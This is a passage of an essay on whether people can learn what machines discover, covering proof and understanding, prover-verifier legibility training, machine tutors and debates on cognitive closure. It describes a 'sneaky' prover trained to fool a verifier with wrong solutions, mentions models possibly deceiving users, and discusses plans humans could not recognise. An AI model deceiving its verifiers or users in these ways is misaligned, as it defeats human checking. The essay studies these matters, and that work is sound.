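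Boyd's argument is convincing when listeners are prepared, but few people are likely to be prepared for a surprising discovery. Will Sawin doubted that even an expert could have solved the unit distance problem from his hint about number fields of increasing degree, and the hint would mean nothing to most other people. The less prepared the listeners are, the more of the work Zagzebski describes the teacher has to do.

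### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston, an American geometer and Fields medalist, thought the purpose of mathematics was to help people understand it. In his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. He believed the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. People knew the theorem was true and still wanted to understand the proof.

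Thurston's example of the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes, shows why understanding is hard to write down. One can think of the derivative as a speed, as the slope of a line that touches a curve, or as what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. He lists seven such ways and says there is no reason for the list to stop. All seven lead to the same mathematics, so the differences between them begin to disappear when someone translates them into exact definitions. A Lean proof can use the derivative many times without conveying the idea of looking at a curve through a microscope.

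Thurston also describes how explanation gets slower as it becomes more formal. One expert can often explain a major new theorem to another in the same subfield in minutes. A talk on it takes an hour, and a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and interrupt, so the speaker finds out what the listener is missing. He says most of the audience at an average talk for mathematicians from all fields gets little from it, and may be lost within five minutes. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof only as a paper, the slowest of these forms.

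Thurston had a personal stake in this. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people often forget that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a great result without ever fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that he was describing the kind of understanding a teacher wants for students, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They were right that informal understanding can be unreliable, but a formal proof now supplies the reliability they wanted, which makes it easier to accept Thurston's view of what else mathematicians need.

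In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, returns to this view, using his own work as an example. One of his best theorems was easy to prove and fairly easy to state. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Other mathematicians adopted this language, and it appeared in a 700-page book. Yet he complains that mathematicians give no credit for definitions and less than none for exposition.

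In this case the discovery was a way of thinking, so whoever found it had already done much of the work needed to teach it. A program rewarded for correct proofs may also find such definitions, but it can succeed without them.

Bessis also describes how a result can go unexplained. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but now thinks he removed the incentive by claiming the result. The same could happen to the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, since anyone who explains one can't claim the theorem.

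### How much a learner can hold in mind

People can keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once. Experts get round this by grouping items into familiar patterns, which psychologists call chunks. A chess master sees a castled king with its rook and three pawns as a single chunk, while a beginner sees five pieces. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master remembered positions hardly better than a weaker player when the pieces were placed at random. The same is true of strong Go players.

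Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that strong players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. They also proposed that masters know larger patterns with gaps for the details that vary from game to game, so masters need to remember only those details.

Chunks help to explain why Boyd's baseball fan understands at once. Her friend's remark adds one item to a pattern she already knows, while a newcomer would have to learn the whole pattern first. Mathematicians build chunks on purpose, and Thurston describes how they break a proof into intermediate results to avoid holding too much logic in mind at once, and replace long technical descriptions with names such as "group". The derivation of commutativity from Wolfram's axiom also has many intermediate results, but nobody knows what most of them are for,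 so readers have to remember each one as a string of symbols.

The same grouping can make an expert a worse teacher, because she no longer notices the separate pieces. In a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, people experienced with mobile phones underestimated how long beginners would need for a task more than people with moderate experience did. Mathematicians may misjudge their audiences in a similar way. Thurston says that when a class doesn't follow, teachers assume the problem is with the students.

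### Michie's two limits

Donald Michie argued that people can use a rule only if it needs neither too much memory nor too much calculation. The game with counters illustrates both limits. Here are three ways to play it perfectly from a pile of up to 100:

| Method | What the player must remember | What the player must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 entries | Nothing |
| Search of every continuation | Only the rules of the game | Up to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ ways the game can go |
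| Short rule | Leave a multiple of four | One remainder |

A determined person could memorise 100 entries, but not a chess tablebase, and nobody could carry out the search by hand. People can both remember the short rule and apply it by hand. Players who already know some chess can do much the same with John Nunn's rules for queen against rook.

Both limits depend on the learner. "Take the remainder after dividing by four" is a single step for most adults and several for a young child.

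A rule can also meet Michie's conditions without including the reason it works. Someone can win every game by leaving a multiple of four counters without knowing why, so she will lose when the rules change to allow taking four at a time.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

A language model trained only to get answers right can become harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). With training, their model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, repeated the work in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

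The researchers then made readability part of the training. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The verifier then trained on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and more often correct.

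The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two had equal power, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. The choice of settings may explain some of this, but the equal-power result also fits what happens when experts write for each other and leave out what a beginner needs.

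The participants only judged whether solutions were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether they could solve the next problem unaided.

Training the prover to write readable solutions also meant that it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report a drop from 80% to 60% and try to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for a weak verifier while keeping the answer. Accuracy on test problems was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% after translation. A single model trained to do both jobs, by a method close to the 2024 one, got only 22.3%.

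This is the most direct evidence that a machine can separate finding an idea from explaining it. But Kim and Lee used small models, and they note that the single model could not reason before writing its solution, which could explain part of the gap. They did not test the translations on people.

Better problem-solvers don't necessarily leave more useful reasoning behind. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, they report that the more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. But their rankings are mixed, since the most accurate model came 11th for helpfulness and the third most accurate came first. The correlation between the 12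 models' overall ranks for accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

The results on length are clearer. The model with the shortest reasoning ranked seventh for helpfulness, while one that wrote more than eight times as much ranked second. A short solution may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

### New words and machine tutors

People may have no word for an idea that only a machine has. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and machines should share new words for such ideas. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. Chess players developed words like this, such as "fork" and "pin", by playing and talking together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's move 37 came from a general idea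 that people have yet to understand.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could explain a new word in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, using examples such as one-sentence answers. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word with the model's description, and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple ideas, the new words produced 92% of the intended change on average, and the model's full descriptions produced 83%.

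Such a test can mislead. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened a second model's replies. But a person would be unlikely to guess that "lack" means "brief", so the synonym would have taught a human reader nothing.

Most of these experiments use machines as readers. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people, so machine readers can be a useful guide to what people understand. But *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which also uses language models to judge interpretability, says it is unclear how well those judgments measure what people can follow.

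A tutor who talks to the learner has less need to guess what she knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should work out what the user knows and choose explanations accordingly. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. They imagine a chess tutor that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It names one of its own ideas, designs puzzles on that idea for her, and answers her questions. Such a tutor would be hard to evaluate because every conversation would be different.

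Part of the proposal has now had a test. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a learner moves through a network of linked points and collects rewards, but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the path the learner took, and may reveal one link. The value of revealing link *x* is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*K*) · (*V*(*K* + *x*) − *V*(*K*))

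Here *K* is a set of links the learner might know, *P*(*K*) is how likely she is to know them given her path, and *V* is the best score she could get with those links. Suppose link A would gain her 10 points, but only if she already knows the link leading to it, and there is a 20% chance that she does. Link B would gain her 6 points and has a 90% chance of being useful. On average A is worth 2 points and B is worth 5.4, so a good teacher reveals B, even though A leads to the bigger reward.

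Some human teachers worked out what the learner was missing, while others followed rules of thumb, such as revealing a link next to a large reward. Most of the language models made choices like the first group's. People also taught better after they had practised marking three links that the learner might not know. The models could do this exercise too, but it didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

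So most of these models can infer what a learner lacks, at least when there are only a few possibilities. But the learners were simulated, and each needed a single fact. A chess player may lack a whole way of looking at positions, and a tutor would have to find that out from the player's comments and moves.

### When the explanation is not the machine's reason

A model's explanation of a result may be fluent without describing how the model found it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the original solution, so a faithful translation could use an entirely different argument. The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code prove the same theorem by partly different arguments. People who study a model's explanation may therefore learn a different idea from the one the model used.

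But an explanation can teach people something true even if it doesn't describe how the machine chose its move. The program that plays the counter game looks up each move in a table and makes no use of multiples of four. A teacher who explains its moves by multiples of four misdescribes the program, but his pupil still learns to win because the rule is true of the game. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish describing a model's reasoning accurately from making its solution readable. A description can be accurate even when the reasoning is bad, while a readable solution lets people check the answer however the model reached it.

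This reply is strongest in mathematics, where a reader can check an argument without knowing where it came from. Reasons for a move in Go or chess are harder to check. The false rule "leave an even number" fits every winning move of the counter program, and a fluent model could produce a convincing defence of it. A reader can expose the error by finding a position where the two explanations allow different moves. With seven counters, the false rule allows a player to take one or three, but only taking three wins.

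Even a correct explanation can miss what was new. A tutor explaining AlphaZero's bishop detour could correctly say that White provokes a weakness near Black's king. Players have known that idea for generations, and it doesn't explain why AlphaZero used it here when a grandmaster did not. To find that out, researchers have to compare the explanation with what happens inside the network. Kim and colleagues also recommend looking inside the model when it might be deceiving its user, since a conversation might not reveal the deception.

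## Whether any idea is beyond what people could learn

Even a perfect tutor can't teach an idea that the learner is unable to understand. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no idea is beyond people in this way, because they can understand anything that any other mind can explain. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people can't understand some truths, much as dogs can't understand the properties of electrons. No experiment can currently settle the question, so it has to be judged largely on the strength of the arguments.

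### People as universal explainers

Deutsch gives his argument in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. Any other mind, however advanced, is also a program running on some computer.
3. So our hardware differs from another mind's only in speed and memory.
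4. People can make up for both with technology.
5. So people can run whatever program allows another mind to understand an idea.
6. A person who runs that program understands the idea.
7. So people can understand anything that another mind can.

The opening step relies on Alan Turing's discovery that one simple machine can imitate every other computer if it has enough time and memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses it in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* to question whether future machines could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. A finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth. With unlimited memory and the right instructions, it could do that and anything else that any known kind of computer can do. Aaronson concludes that computing power has a ceiling, and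 that machines above a certain threshold differ only in speed.

The weak step is the sixth, because someone can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose a clerk who has never heard of chess is given AlphaZero's millions of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. If she lived long enough to finish the arithmetic, she would write down "bishop to g5". She would have run the whole program and found a move that a grandmaster missed, but she wouldn't know why it was good, or even that it was a move in a game. The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself has not learned Chinese, and the question here is what people can learn.

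Deutsch has a better version of the step. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain needed for love. An artificial device could send the rest of the brain the same signals as the missing part would, and the person could then feel love. A similar device might let someone understand an alien idea, not just carry out instructions. But this changes the claim from saying that people can learn the idea to saying that engineers could turn them into beings who can. Deutsch accepts that the same is true of apes, since he thinks someone could in principle give an ape a human mind by rewiring its neurons, though he considers this highly immoral. Because the argument applies equally well to apes, it doesn't show that people are special.

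Deutsch's defenders can answer that he never relied on computation alone. A LessWrong commenter called alanf points out that Deutsch distinguishes a universal computer from a universal explainer, a being that can create any explanation. Deutsch also treats hardware and software as separate halves of the argument in the interview. So his claim depends on whether human software can create every explanation, which Turing's discovery can't show.

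Deutsch supports this half by arguing that creativity is all or nothing. Patel describes a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like a small theory followed by a test. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that also happens to work on doors. He adds that no animal can tell a story, which he considers the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. If Patel is right that creativity comes in degrees, people may have only a limited amount of it too. Deutsch's reply may explain the cat's behavior, but it doesn't show that people can explain everything.

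His other argument is that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. Anyone can say that a problem is beyond us, he argues, so the claim is worth little without an explanation of why. Logicians gave such an explanation when they showed that some mathematical statements are undecidable. Brett Hall, who defends Deutsch's view in Naval (2021), *It’s Mind Blowing That Our Minds Can’t Be Blown*, goes further and calls the idea of physics we can't understand an "appeal to the supernatural". Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* concludes that the vision is delusional. Deutsch is right to ask for a reason, but the lack of a good argument for a limit is not evidence that there is none, because a creature with a gap in its understanding might well be unable to explain it.

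### Differences between people, and the use of paper

Patel tests the theory with a national survey in which, he says, 21% to 24% of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have brain damage. He thinks they lack a whole culture of logic and mathematics, and that most have no strong reason to acquire it. Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, whereas some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and learned new languages quickly. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replies that the twins may share an unmeasured trait that affects how adults treat them.

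This makes the theory very hard to test, because any failure to learn can be attributed to a lack of interest or preparation. Deutsch acknowledges that no experiment could refute his view that every interesting problem is soluble. Resolving the dispute about IQ also would not settle whether people can learn what machines discover. If everyone could learn quantum computing, this would show only that people can learn what other people have already understood, and even if some people couldn't, others might still be able to learn whatever a machine discovers.

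A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* says that some concepts may be too big for anyone's working memory, but that people can get round this with pen and paper or a computer. Another objects that presumably not everybody can do this, and asks at what IQ people suddenly become able to. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a critic argues that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so a limit on how big our ideas can be is also a limit on what kinds of ideas we can have.

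The derivation of logic from Wolfram's axiom suggests that writing things down doesn't solve the whole problem. Every step of the derivation is written down, but a reader still has to combine the steps in her head, and more writing doesn't help her find chunks that would let her do this.

### Minds that are closed to some truths

McGinn's claim is about types of mind, not individuals. By his definition, quoted in Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. The obstacle has to be in the mind itself. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe isn't closure, because a much cleverer creature in our position couldn't see past it either.

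McGinn's main example is consciousness. He believes there is an ordinary scientific explanation of how the brain produces experience, but that people can't reach it. He thinks we understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. We can explain a wall this way, as a combination of bricks, but he argues that we will never understand how any combination of unconscious brain cells produces a feeling.

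The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, from mysteries, which they never could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the human condition one of "epistemic boundedness", meaning that the structure of the mind limits what we can know. Both appeal to biology. Evolution shaped the brain for survival in a particular environment, and finding food and avoiding predators did not require the ability to understand the universe.

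The comparison with animals is the best part of the case that some ideas are beyond us. Every other species seems to have limits that no amount of teaching removes, and it would be surprising if ours were the one exception. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. But a dog doesn't know that electrons exist and can't ask about them, while people can describe what they don't understand, write it down and work on it for centuries. This gives us a far better chance of understanding it, though we may still be unable to understand the answers to some questions we can ask.

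Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to state a true theory, or they might have one that makes no intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the second. According to the theory, a particle can be in two places at once, which nobody can really picture, yet physicists use the theory's equations to predict what particles do. People can also grasp a false theory, as astronomers did when they thought the sun went round the earth. McGinn's evidence is mostly that the mind–body problem bewilders us, but Vlerick and Boudry argue that bewilderment doesn't prevent scientists from finding a correct theory.

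Vlerick and Boudry are right about McGinn's argument, and they add that they haven't shown the human mind is open to everything. But their reply helps less than it seems to with the question of learning from machines. If having a true theory means only that somebody has written it down, a machine could end every case of closure by printing the theory. Nobody would then be closed to the reasons behind the Riemann hypothesis, even if the proof remained unreadable. Vlerick and Boudry do also require a coherent network of ideas that fits the facts, but they don't say how much of that network anyone has to hold in mind.

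Physicists can apply quantum mechanics to new problems and teach students to do the same, which is most of what "understanding" has meant in the other cases. They lack a picture of it that feels natural, but what feels natural can change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the moving earth and deadly microbes once seemed just as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now. These examples are encouraging but one-sided, because we can list only the barriers that people have already overcome.

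An earlier paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), distinguishes the unaided mind from the "assisted mind", which has the help of notation, instruments and other people. Hardly anyone can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, but a schoolchild can do it on paper. Biologists used microscopes to study bacteria too small to see with the naked eye. Evolution explains the limits of the unaided brain, and those limits are weak evidence of what people can learn together. The strongest case for cognitive closure would therefore be an idea that people still couldn't understand after trying new notation, new instruments and cooperation, which takes far longer to establish than a philosopher's failure to understand it.

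### A plan nobody would recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes an easier distinction to test, between predicting a good move and recognising one. People often fail to predict a stronger player's moves. As Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Cognitive uncontainability*, anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. But a player who could never have found a move may see that it is good as soon as she is shown it. Yudkowsky is more concerned with plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance.

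His example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Bringing in cold water from a river would make sense to the person, even if they hadn't thought of it, but a drawing of an air conditioner would not. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, has no reason to expect the drawing to describe anything useful.

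The example includes only a drawing, with no demonstration or explanation. If someone switched the machine on, the man would recognise within minutes that it worked. With a good teacher he could probably learn why, since people had much the same brains a thousand years ago. The unsigned page *strong uncontainability*, which moves the example to the tenth century, also says that both sides were biologically *Homo sapiens*. The example therefore shows how much people can fail to know even when they could learn it. The page leaves open whether a machine might have methods that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work, as a chimpanzee might see an air conditioner and never learn how it cools the room.

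The page gives reasons for and against expecting plans that we wouldn't recognise. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by new ways to influence it. People in each century have also found methods that those in earlier centuries would not have believed, so we are unlikely to be the first to know all the relevant laws. But some fields leave little room for surprises. No strategy can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and chemists know enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold. The page also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. The absence of aliens would be even harder to explain if some very clever mind could travel faster than light, which is weak evidence that no mind can.

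In games and formal mathematics, people can find out that a machine's idea works before they know why, by looking at the result of a game or running a proof checker. This gives them a reason to keep studying the idea. In medicine or economics, they might dismiss a good idea because it looks like nonsense, or need years of trials to find out that it works.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

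In mathematics, some short theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. Nobody disputes this limit, which follows in a few lines from a discovery of the 1930s.

Alonzo Church and Turing showed that, for any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can take every statement and correctly report whether the system proves it. Now suppose that a program could calculate a limit *f*(*n*), such that every theorem with *n* symbols has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. Then anyone could use it as follows:

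1. Take a statement with *n* symbols and calculate *f*(*n*).
2. List every string of up to *f*(*n*) symbols, which is a finite list.
3. Check whether any of them is a valid proof of the statement.
4. If one is, the statement is a theorem. If none is, it isn't, because a theorem would have had a proof on the list.

This procedure would do what Church and Turing showed to be impossible, so no computable limit on proof length exists. For example, some theorem must have a shortest proof longer than 10^(10^*n*) symbols, where *n* is the number of symbols in the theorem. There must be infinitely many such theorems, because if there were only finitely many, one could raise the limit to cover them and it would still be computable.

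There is a limit to how long a theorem's shortest proof can be, but no program can calculate it in general. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) derives one from a program that contains the theorem and searches through all possible proofs, shortest first. When the program finds a proof that works, it prints the proof and stops. The "busy beaver" function gives the longest output that any program of a given length can print before it stops, so it also limits the length of this proof. But the function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

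None of this gives machines an advantage. A machine can't print a proof that is too long for the universe any more than a person can read it, so theorems that have only such proofs are not machine discoveries. The proofs that matter for learning are those short enough for a machine to write but too long for a person to read. The argument doesn't establish how many interesting theorems are in that range, or whether the proof a machine finds is anywhere near the shortest. The first code for the Riemann hypothesis was more than 200 times longer than necessary.

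The argument is also about how long a proof is, which is different from how hard it is to understand. A reader may understand a proof of a million nearly identical steps by grasping one step and seeing why it repeats, but the 18-step proof of commutativity is still hard to explain.

The length of a proof also depends on which axioms people accept. Kurt Gödel claimed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function, measuring length in steps rather than symbols. Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* gives the claim for a sequence of systems, in which the first covers numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, and so on. Gödel published no proof, and the first known one appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994). People who learn to reason about sets of numbers can therefore prove some facts about numbers whose proofs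 would otherwise be hopelessly long. A new concept can clearly bring some truths within reach, although the stronger system has theorems of its own whose proofs are too long to read.

### What is possible and what is feasible

Deutsch treats speed and memory as practical matters. He notes that some problems of finding the shortest route through many cities would take us longer than the age of the universe, but he doesn't count this as a limit on what we can understand. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that differences of this size are too large to treat as details. For example, anyone can write down a thousand-digit number, but nobody could count up to it, and a person can read a 400-page book but not every possible book of that length.

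Aaronson's main example is a 1956 letter in which Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how hard it is to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Unlike the question that Church and Turing answered, this one is always solvable, because a computer can try every string of that length. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2^*n* strings, which is a 302-digit number for *n* = 1,000. Aaronson says that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer had checked them all.

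Faster hardware helps very little with such a search. A computer a thousand times as fast can check about a thousand times as many strings, but each added symbol doubles the number of strings, so it can search for proofs only about ten symbols longer (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If a method takes *n*² steps instead, the same computer can handle problems about 32 times as large. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows like a fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. The division isn't perfect, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would be useless in practice, but Aaronson reports that it usually matches what people can compute. So step 4 of Deutsch's argument, that technology can make up for any difference in speed and memory, is true only of some differences, and people need a better method to overcome the rest.

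The same theory gives one reason for optimism about learning, which is that finding a solution can be much harder than checking it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,633 takes some work, but anyone who is told "89 and 97" can check the answer in a minute. Most computer scientists believe that many problems will always be harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved the general form of this claim, known as P ≠ NP. People who learn from a machine don't have to repeat its search, so they may be able to learn things they could never have found themselves.

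Checking a machine's discovery works only if the search ends in something short. A list of White's moves isn't enough to confirm the longest chess wins, because the proof has to cover every possible defence by Black. Checking may also teach very little. For example, a pupil who multiplies 89 by 97 to check a factorisation is no better at factorising the next number.

### Ideas that arrive faster than people can learn them

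Even if people could learn every idea that machines find, they might not have time to learn most of them. Aaronson imagines a human who thinks ten thousand times as fast as the rest of us. He doubts that this person would be incomprehensible, but we could follow him only "in extreme slow motion". An hour of his thinking would take an ordinary person 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and a year of it would take far longer than a lifetime.

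The same problem can arise even if no single idea is hard to learn. Suppose that machines find 1,000 worthwhile ideas a year in some field, and its specialists can learn 100 a year. After ten years, the backlog will be 9,000 ideas. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's 700 or so manuscripts of October 2026 all appeared on a single day.

More readers can help if the ideas are independent, because different people can study different ones, but they help much less if each idea depends on the one before. If 40 ideas form such a chain and each takes a year to learn, a person needs at least 40 years to understand the last one properly, however many colleagues study the others. A group could divide the chain among its members, but each of them would have to take the earlier ideas on trust.

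The remedy is to shorten the chain, as mathematicians did when they simplified the unit distance disproof. Machines can help with this rewriting, and a good tutor might reduce a year of study to a month. This would be enough only if explanations improved about as fast as discoveries accumulated. Deutsch proposes speeding up human thinking with the same technology that makes the machines fast, but there is no way to do this yet.

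Deutsch accepts that the universe may allow only a finite amount of computation. People would still be free, he says, to decide whether to use it for mathematics, music or something nobody has invented yet. They are also free to decide how to use their time for learning, but choosing well is harder. A specialist with 9,000 unread ideas would need to know which ones are worth a year of study before studying them.
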